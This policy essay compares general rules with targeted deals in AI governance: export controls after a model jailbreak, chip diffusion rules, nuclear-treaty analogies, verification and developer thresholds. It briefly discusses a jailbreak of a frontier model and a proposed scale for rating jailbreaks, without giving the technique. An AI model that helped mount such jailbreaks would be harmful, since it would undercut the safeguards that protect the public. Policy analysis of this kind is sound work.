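If Anthropic's tests were right, the order removed very little danger, because anyone who wanted the same help could have used GPT-5.5 or downloaded Kimi K2.7. If the government knew of a more serious problem, restricting only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would make more sense, because perhaps no other model had the same abilities. An order to one company works well against a danger that only that company's model creates. But rivals catch up within months, and each time one does, officials will probably have to issue another order or make a request like the one to OpenAI.

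The order also did not specify which models Commerce considered dangerous or how serious a jailbreak had to be to prompt action, which left other developers guessing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for companies that build on these models, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advises these companies to prepare for controls on any frontier model, for instance by working out which of their foreign employees use one. Following this advice is expensive, and nobody knows whether another order will come, so some companies will spend money on controls they never need, while others will do nothing and lose access without warning.

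Commerce had a more general option. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could specify the technical features that cause concern in a new entry on its control list, under the category for technologies it has not yet classified. Any developer whose model had those features would then need a licence. The rule would still be restrictive, and officials would need to know enough about the danger to describe it, but it would treat GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 alike.

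Anthropic is drafting part of such a description with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same thing. A government could set a score above which a developer must act, but it would be wise to test the scale first because the companies writing it would benefit from low scores.

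### Emergency powers and unpublished criteria

The best defence of the June order is that officials thought they faced an emergency that no rule covered. Kaplow's argument about frequency supports deciding such cases as they arise. The government could also restore access to a model within days if the order proved mistaken, but it could not undo an attack on a power grid. Describing the problem in public might have shown attackers how to exploit it.

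These arguments justify acting before a rule exists, but they are much weaker grounds for keeping the reasons from Anthropic. The company already knew how its model worked and needed the details to fix the fault, so a confidential explanation would have improved safety. Once the classifier blocked the technique, there was also less need for secrecy from attackers, and the government could have published the standard it had applied without helping them.

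Anthropic also accepts emergency powers in principle and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argues that if officials applied the June standard to every developer, none could release a new model, because every model has some narrow jailbreak. This may be exaggerated, but the government cannot easily rebut it while the standard is secret. If Anthropic is right, officials can use the standard to restrict any model and will have to choose which ones.

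A time limit would keep most of the speed and remove some of this danger. American federal courts already use one. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. Under a similar limit, Commerce could still have restricted both models on 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to give Anthropic written reasons or let the order lapse. The rule could also have required Commerce to explain why those reasons did not apply to comparable models. By then officials had met the company's engineers and were ready to release Mythos 5 to trusted partners, so they probably knew enough to write the explanation.

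## Agreements with particular countries

Governments also choose between generic and targeted instruments when they deal with each other. A state that wants others to limit AI development, or wants to keep advanced chips away from its rivals, can seek a common treaty, write one rule for all foreign buyers, or bargain with each country. The United States has tried the last two with AI chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers, and four months later it dropped the rule and turned to individual deals.

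### Threats and inducements behind the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is generic in form, since every state outside the five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons on the same terms. But the United States and the Soviet Union also bribed and threatened particular countries to get them to sign. Verdier considers these bilateral deals an efficient part of the regime and sorts the other states by how burdensome it would be for them to comply.

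| Cost of giving up the weapons | What the superpowers did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Relied on the treaty's own terms, which offered access to peaceful nuclear technology | Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Morocco |
| Intermediate | Added security guarantees, aid or threats | Norway, South Korea, Taiwan |
| High | Left them outside, sometimes with sanctions | India, Pakistan, Israel |

South Korea shows how the middle group worked. It planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there, promised to keep its troops in the country, and blocked the sale.

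As in Thompson and Verdier's later model, common terms waste inducements on states that would have joined for less, while every separate deal has to be negotiated. The nuclear version adds cheating. Two rival neighbours each decide whether to arm, which costs c. If only one of them arms, it gains z and the other loses z. The superpowers offer a reward a for joining, and threaten a penalty d for staying out and a penalty s for cheating. A state joins and disarms if

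a ≥ z − c − d.

Inspectors miss a cheat with probability q, in which case the cheat keeps the reward. If the superpowers pay the smallest reward that works, the penalty for cheating has to be at least

s = (z − c) × q/(1 − q) + d.

If z is 5 and c and d are both 1, the reward is 3. A penalty of 5 is then needed to deter cheating if inspectors miss half of all cheats, but 2 is enough if they miss only a fifth. Good inspections therefore make a treaty easier to enforce without severe threats. Raising d from 1 to 2 cuts the reward to 2. If inspectors miss half of all cheats, it also raises the penalty needed from 5 to 6, because a member with a smaller reward has less to lose when it is caught.

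Verdier tested the theory on the dates when countries ratified the treaty. In his preferred comparison of 157 countries, a long-running rivalry with another state lowered the rate of ratification by 41%, and a superpower's promise of defence raised it by 71%. A large increase in American aid raised it by only 4%. The result for defence promises is less certain than it looks, because it became statistically significant only when he accounted separately for members of the Rio Pact, an inter-American defence treaty. These members ratified at less than half the rate of comparable countries, and he has no ready explanation for this.

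Verdier's account of the suppliers is more relevant to AI. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified at about half the rate of other years. He blames a split among the countries that sold nuclear technology. France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build fuel plants when the United States, Canada and Australia wanted tighter limits. Inspections were also so weak that Iraq hid a weapons programme with 7,000 employees. Ratifications picked up once the suppliers cooperated again, but the Cold War was ending at the same time, and his data cannot separate the two explanations. If he is right about the suppliers, a state that controls the best AI chips can attach conditions to them only while buyers have no other supplier.

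### Narrow and deep, or broad and shallow

The leading state's power may also affect the kind of agreement it seeks. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leader that asks other states to contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as clean air. The leader chooses which states to ask and sets one level of effort for every member. Small states add little by contributing and get most of the benefit even if they don't, so they drop out first when the demand rises. The leader can therefore get a lot of effort from a few large states or a little from many.

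Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of imaginary worlds, keeping the other states' combined size at 2 and varying the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. In worlds with many small states, the smallest leaders demanded an effort of 1.80 and built coalitions with a combined size of 0.88, while the largest demanded 2.86 and built coalitions with a combined size of 0.64. A very powerful leader builds a small coalition and demands more of it because it wants intensive cooperation and loses little when small states leave. A weaker leader needs more partners, so it has to ask less of them.

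If the leader can instead shut out states that don't contribute, every state in the model contributes, because it would otherwise get nothing. The leader loses something by shutting states out, but a large enough leader always gains more than it loses. Only some of the benefits in AI policy can be withheld this way. If a few countries refrain from building a dangerous model, everyone is safer, including countries that promised nothing. But a chip exporter can refuse to sell to one country and sell freely to its neighbour. The model therefore predicts that a dominant United States would discriminate between countries over chips, but might lead only a small coalition on safety.

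The model is less relevant to individual deals than this suggests, because Stone and colleagues assume equal effort. They acknowledge that a leader would do better by setting a separate quota for each country, which would bring every state in, but they rule this out as unrealistic. Verdier's theory, by contrast, is about such tailored terms.

The model also fits history only with an added explanation. British trade became more bilateral when Britain was strongest, and the United States made bilateral deals in the 1930s, as the model predicts. But after 1945 an even stronger United States built broad, multilateral institutions. Stone and colleagues explain that it needed allies against the Soviet Union, so excluding them would have been too damaging. That is plausible, but a rivalry with China could justify either bilateral deals or broad institutions today.

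### Most-favoured-nation treatment

Most-favoured-nation treatment can turn a bilateral deal into a general rule. Suppose country A cuts its tariff on cars from 20% to 10% in a deal with country B. If A has promised most-favoured-nation treatment to country C, the 10% tariff also applies to C's cars, although C gave up nothing. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 made this treatment a basic duty of its members, with exceptions for arrangements such as free-trade areas.

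Tariff cuts spread in this way only because governments arranged it, and Stone and colleagues, following the political scientist Kenneth Oye, treat the benefit as a deliberately created public good. Small countries can wait for others to bargain, but large countries put up with this because a separate treaty between every pair of countries would take so much work. Ten countries would need 45 treaties, and a hundred would need 4,950.

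Negotiators have found ways to limit the free riding. They can make every country cut its tariffs by the same percentage, though a uniform cut ignores differences between economies. Verdier describes another, the "principal supplier" rule, under which only the largest supplier of a product can ask for a lower tariff on it. If B makes 80% of the cars that A imports, B gets most of the benefit of the cut it bargained for, and only a fifth goes to countries that offered nothing in return.

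Until 1923, the United States used a conditional version of most-favoured-nation treatment, under which C would get the 10% tariff only if it offered A something equivalent to what B had given. This would suit chips better than the automatic version. The United States might allow one country more chips because its data centres are well guarded, and would not want to give the same quota to a country with poor security. A conditional clause would offer the quota to any country that accepted the same safeguards, which would turn the first deal into a generic offer, provided that American officials could not turn down a country that met the conditions.

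### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, included a similar offer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives these terms for large chip purchases.

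| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 named partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap for buyers based there |
| Second | Most of the world | About 50,000 chips per country for 2025–27, or up to twice that with an agreement between governments |
| Third | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Officials presume that they will refuse a licence |

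A buyer outside the third tier could get about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claimed that this exemption covered the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals.

Companies could also apply for their own limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A company from a second-tier country could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the country's basic cap. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these chips did not count against the country's cap.

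In return, the company had to report its chips twice a year, pass annual security audits and follow detailed rules for its buildings, including a ban on windows around the servers. Its government also needed an arrangement with the United States. If either government withdrew from that arrangement, the company could lose its status even if it had followed all the rules.

American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter of it in countries outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries.

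The rule would also have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in several domestic compute thresholds. Officials would normally have refused exports of these weights to users based outside the first tier. Weights published for anyone to download were exempt.

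The threshold for weights could also rise without a new decision. A closed model was exempt if its training used less compute than it would take to match the best openly published model. For example, if matching that model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. This makes sense for keeping a capability from foreign rivals, because they could already download a model as good. It would not suit a law meant to make models safe, since two equally capable models can both be dangerous.

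The rule's first tier was a fixed list of countries. It included Spain but not Poland or Portugal, although all three belong to NATO and the EU, and there were no published criteria by which Poland and Portugal could qualify. The same basic cap applied to every country in the second tier. These countries could obtain better terms but could not join the first tier, and Harithas (2025) compared a country in this position to a passenger who can upgrade to business class but never to first.

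The Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups, as in Verdier's account, but treated them almost in reverse. In the nuclear case, reluctant states received the largest inducements. Under the Diffusion Rule, the closest partners got the best terms and the fewest conditions because the United States already trusted their export controls. That may have been sensible protection against smuggling, but it was a weak way to win over countries wavering between American and Chinese technology.

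### From one rule to separate deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) claims that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement, which might be tied to tariff negotiations, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*.

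The Biden White House had claimed that the same rule would simplify licensing and show partners how to benefit from American AI. Each description was accurate for some countries. Gulf states already needed licences for advanced chips, so the rule gave them a clearer way to buy. Poland had been able to buy the chips freely, so the cap was a new restriction. The caps never took effect, so nobody can say how well they would have worked.

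The Gulf deals began the same week, when President Trump visited the region. The United States and the UAE announced plans for a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its announcement mentioned strict security and reporting requirements but did not list them.

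In a deal like this, the United States can trade chips for things it would struggle to require through a general rule, such as investment in American data centres. Few other second-tier countries could have offered that. The administration also argued that Gulf states would buy Chinese technology if they could not get American chips. Critics in Congress worried that the chips would end up in China, or that too much of the world's computing power would move to the Gulf. How serious these risks are depends on the security conditions. The Diffusion Rule's conditions had been published in detail, so outsiders could at least judge whether they were strict enough.

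China is now competing for the same countries. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that President Xi Jinping promised to help align technical standards through a new group of 29 countries, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Trump administration also wants to spread American AI, but more selectively, to partners it trusts. That preference fits Stone and colleagues' prediction for a dominant supplier. As China's offer becomes more attractive, the United States will lose more by leaving a country out.

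### Chip sales to China

The United States also began negotiating access for Chinese buyers, whom the Diffusion Rule would have shut out almost completely. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Opponents replied that China was short of computing power and that the chips would help its army and AI laboratories.

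According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That is more than 17 times the number the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical second-tier country by default, though the chips may differ in power. The Pentagon now lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. A *New York Times* investigation found other approved buyers with ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers.

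None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of how officials judged individual buyers than of what China gained. Officials who approve buyers one at a time can in principle examine each more closely than they would when applying a general rule. In this case they approved companies that another part of the government considered a military risk.

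Policy tightened in November 2026, partly through general measures:

- On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.
- On 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.
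- Members of Congress circulated language from four chip bills to add to the annual defence act. One of these bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, now includes a permanent ban that covers both selling China the most advanced chips and letting it use them remotely.

House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. A statutory ban would still be targeted, since it would apply to a named country, but it would remove officials' discretion over individual Chinese buyers. Lawmakers who distrusted the administration's use of that discretion therefore had a reason to want such a ban.

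### The China-US dialogue and treaty proposals

US export controls limit what China can buy, but they do not commit either country to restrain its own developers. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Such talks can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they do not limit what models either country may train.

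*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is among the strictest treaty proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published the draft in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act, and would have prohibited the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

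The draft would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need roughly two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Secret training would therefore be very slow unless someone linked many small unregistered clusters together.

Each party to an agreement would need to check that the other was complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides the methods by how much cooperation they require. A government can use satellite images to look for undeclared data centres, or study energy use and customs records, without the other's permission. Inspecting a data centre or a chip factory requires consent. Other methods, such as chips that report their location, depend on rules about how manufacturers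 build the hardware.

Satellites can find a large building but cannot show what its chips are computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare these records with the developer's account of its training runs. If 1% of a country's chips held evidence of a banned run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips, so it would not hold if some were in a hidden data centre.

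In Verdier's formula, such checks are valuable because they lower q. At present, each government would probably expect to miss much of the other's cheating, and would want to threaten a severe penalty. But neither could easily impose one on an equal. Better verification may therefore matter more between China and the United States than it did in the nuclear treaty, where two superpowers were mostly policing weaker states.

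### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. The organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organization would check whether that government's system met the standards.

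Members would enforce the scheme by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised AI chips to those jurisdictions. A country with no interest in AI safety might still join to keep selling to members. Trager and colleagues model this partly on aviation, where an international body audits how governments oversee their airlines, and countries can refuse flights from places with poor oversight.

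Certification would be a generic instrument if any jurisdiction that met the standards had a right to a certificate. Poland could then have gained the same access to chips as Spain by meeting them, instead of asking the United States to move it up a tier. Certifying jurisdictions would also spare the certifying organisation from inspecting every developer, but the organisation would have to trust governments to be honest about companies they may regard as national champions.

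The trade penalties would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether a foreign engineer used an uncertified AI model to design a car part. Excluding the United States or China would also be expensive for everyone else, and an agency might lower its standards to avoid threatening it. The scheme looks more useful for bringing smaller countries up to a standard that the largest ones already accept.

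### Could two countries do the work of a treaty?

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable models. A deal between their governments could therefore cover most frontier development after a single negotiation, without needing the support of a hundred states that train nothing comparable. Each government has strong intelligence services and a direct interest in monitoring the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War, when they limited most of the world's nuclear weapons through treaties that only the two of them signed.

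The deal would cover a smaller share of developers as AI became cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how, after someone demonstrates a new capability, the number of actors who would find it worth its cost keeps growing as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. For illustration, if reproducing a capability cost $1 billion and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $31 million after five years, which is within reach of many companies and governments outside the two countries.

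A domestic compute threshold would automatically cover a new developer, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Even a general treaty open to every country would not cover one that preferred to build the banned models. The two leading states could penalize refusal, as the superpowers did for nuclear weapons, by withholding chips and cloud services from countries that stayed out.

A deal to limit AI would have to include at least the countries that make the chips, so it would be closer to a group agreement than a bilateral one. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. If Verdier is right about why ratifications slumped after 1977, disagreement among suppliers can weaken a regime even when both superpowers want it to succeed.

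The remaining countries would also have to accept limits they had no part in writing. India has refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it lets five states keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. A deal that let China and the United States keep their most capable models while barring others from catching up would invite the same objection. Applying a compute limit to Chinese and American developers as well would avoid most of that objection.

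## How concentration among developers changes the choice

A deal between two governments could cover most frontier development only because so few companies train the most capable models, though how few depends on what one counts. This concentration also affects domestic regulation, making deals with individual companies easier but giving each company more power over the officials who negotiate with it.

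### Counting developers, chips and models

Five American developers probably had the most computing power in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
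| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. If these five developers were the whole industry, the index would be about 2,220. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

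But the five developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts the working total at very roughly 16 million H100-equivalents. The rest runs systems such as advertising and smaller language models. Measured as shares of that total, the five add only about 325 points to the index. A rule for everyone who uses AI chips would therefore cover a far larger and more varied group than a rule for frontier training, which concerns a handful of companies.

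The owners of the chips are a different group again. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Officials who want to monitor training runs could therefore start with the owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests letting developers use large amounts of compute only if they accept oversight, which works best when compute has few suppliers.

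Even a few developers can release many models. Epoch AI's table of releases lists GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026. An official who designated each model would have made six decisions in that time, not counting the smaller and "Pro" versions, instead of the single decision needed to designate OpenAI.

The number of countries is the most stable of these counts. The United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. Every model that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October, according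 to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

These lags are uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects points out that the standard comparisons test coding with very simple tools, not the software that developers train their models to use. A lag can also shrink suddenly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, ranked third on one independent index a day after it was announced in July 2026.

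Whether a company counts as a frontier developer depends on how far it lags behind the frontier. The typical Chinese leader qualifies under the one-year definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* but usually would not under a four-month cutoff.

### Bargaining power

With five or ten developers, separate agreements are often the better choice under the break-even formula, and any saving from a general rule is small. Monitoring is also cheaper, because a regulator can give each developer its own team of examiners. A general rule still covers the next company to enter the field and provides the protections against favouritism that don't depend on the number of developers.

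Having so few developers also strengthens the companies' bargaining position. In an industry of 100 equally sized firms, a voluntary agreement that one firm refuses leaves out only 1% of the industry, whereas an agreement that OpenAI refuses leaves out more than a quarter of the five leading developers' compute. Officials who need OpenAI's signature for the agreement to look credible will probably make a concession to get it, and the other developers will then ask for the same.

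A developer cannot refuse to comply with a binding law, but it can still threaten to withhold its products. That threat is more credible in a smaller market, because an American developer would lose little revenue by skipping a small country, whereas leaving the United States would ruin it. A small country therefore gains more from copying a larger neighbour's rule than from bargaining alone.

### Information and capture

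Regulators also depend on these companies for information. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check whether a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. British testers have no legal right to examine models before release and do so by agreement with developers.

Outside researchers have the same problem, as Epoch's estimates in the table above show. OpenAI published the electrical power of its data centres, so Epoch's estimate for it is fairly reliable. For Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the main evidence is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. The gap could have several innocent explanations,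 such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. A regulator with legal powers could ask the company, but would still need someone able to judge the answer.

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) showed that a regulator can judge each firm by the costs of comparable firms, so that no firm gains by exaggerating its own. Regulators can use this method in industries with many similar firms, provided the firms don't collude. Five developers with different chips, business models and safety practices are a poor basis for comparison. If all five claim that some precaution is impossible, there may be no other developer that has tried it.

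Capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gains enough to make the effort worthwhile. Both arguments apply to frontier developers. These companies also employ most of the people who understand the technology, so examiners are most likely to move next to a company they now examine.

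It isn't obvious whether generic or targeted instruments resist capture better. Five companies can lobby together for a weak general rule, and a rule with expensive paperwork may suit them if it keeps out smaller rivals. But a general rule is public, whereas a soft bargain with one developer may never come out. Rivalry between developers gives some protection in either case. Amazon told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Google would object to a concession to OpenAI that hurt it and could afford lawyers to fight it.

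### Lists that go out of date

A list of leading developers goes out of date as listed companies fall behind and others catch up. Inflection was among the seven original signatories of the White House commitments in 2023. Less than a year later, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection was no longer a serious contender at the frontier. xAI, which was not on the list, had a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP about 19 months after its launch.

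Suppose officials draw up a list each January of every company whose models can do some dangerous task. If followers trail by four to seven months, they will reach the same capability between May and August but stay off the list until the following January. Reviewing the list every quarter would shorten the gap but require more decisions. A general test covers companies as soon as they meet it, although a badly chosen test may never cover the followers.

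### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the best test is based on the company. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. Because the test includes planned spending, a well-funded newcomer would have duties before it finished its first model.

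They give several reasons besides the weaknesses of compute thresholds. The group of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models, and legislators can follow it more easily. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups and lets the regulator's few experts focus on the developers that matter most.

They also argue that some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each too small to attract attention alone. It might combine a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that does. A law that covers only models above a certain size can easily miss all of these.

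Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what a "new" model is. Developers constantly adjust, combine and re-release their models. If a law requires a disclosure for each new one, lawyers will argue over whether a given update counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running. The company would also file extra reports before unusually risky decisions.

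Ball and Ramakrishnan expect two objections to a test based on high spending. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. American law can already counter this, for example by treating companies under common control as one, and the attempt would be obvious in an industry this small. The second, more serious objection is that the test won't reach companies far behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own regime, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

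### The California Report's objection

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, concludes that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable". These thresholds use customary measures of company size, such as headcount. Small companies can build influential and possibly risky models, and the report gives China's DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also small by some conventional measures. A threshold based on overall size would also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

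Four hypothetical companies show how much of this applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The last column uses a test from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the campaign group ARI. A company meets the test if it spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year and has either a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP or a training run intended to reach that level.

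| Company | Revenue above $500 million, with no other test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | ARI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $8 billion on general AI research, $20 billion revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Investor-funded newcomer: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $1.5 billion on research (including $600 million on training), no revenue | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
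| Efficient developer: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $200 million on research, $100 million revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Supermarket chain with narrow forecasting models, $50 billion revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on broadly capable AI, so their measure would not cover a supermarket. The California report cautions against customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure takes those specifics into account. The two therefore disagree less than their headline positions suggest.

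They do give different results for an efficient developer, which is a realistic case. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5, which may have used about eleven times as much. A $1 billion test would have missed Anthropic in 2023, the year it signed the White House commitments, unless its other research costs exceeded the $433 million it spent on compute.

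How much it matters if a law misses a follower depends on the law's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want the government to learn what is happening at the frontier, so missing a follower matters little if the leaders showed the same capability months before. But a law meant to stop anyone from releasing a model that helps build a biological weapon fails if it misses the follower. The California report recommends matching the threshold to the law's purpose, which suggests using company spending in the first case and capability tests in the second.

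Spending on frontier AI can also be hard to measure. The report prefers figures that outsiders can check, and warns that companies which decide for themselves whether a law covers them often conclude that it doesn't. Audited accounts make spending easier to check, but Epoch could not cleanly separate frontier AI from advertising systems within Google and Meta, and accountants would face the same difficulty. This hardly matters for those two companies, since both must be far above the $1 billion threshold, but it would matter for a bank or carmaker near it, which would have good reason to classify its AI spending as something else.

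Neither side wants training compute to be the only test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law that uses a compute trigger and then regulates the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step.

### ARI's blueprint

ARI proposes, roughly, that the law cover only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. This limits the law to a handful of rich developers, and the spending threshold covers investor-funded newcomers that a revenue test would miss. But a developer efficient enough to use less compute and spend less money could fall below both thresholds. ARI also accepts that compute will become a worse proxy, so it would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

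Each covered developer would publish a safety framework, as the state laws already require, but the government would set minimum standards for its contents. Federal examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Each developer would be assigned a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to examine its safety practices alongside separate teams that test the models. ARI wants both kinds of team because tests can reveal a dangerous capability the developer ignored, and examiners can find out that a test was never run.

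The developers would also report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and within four business days of any material change. This information would be the hardest for a regulator to get elsewhere.

ARI expects private verifiers to take over some of the checking if a market for them develops, and most of its protections against capture apply to them. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would use the money to pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers and government examiners would rotate and face limits on taking jobs with the companies they had examined. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

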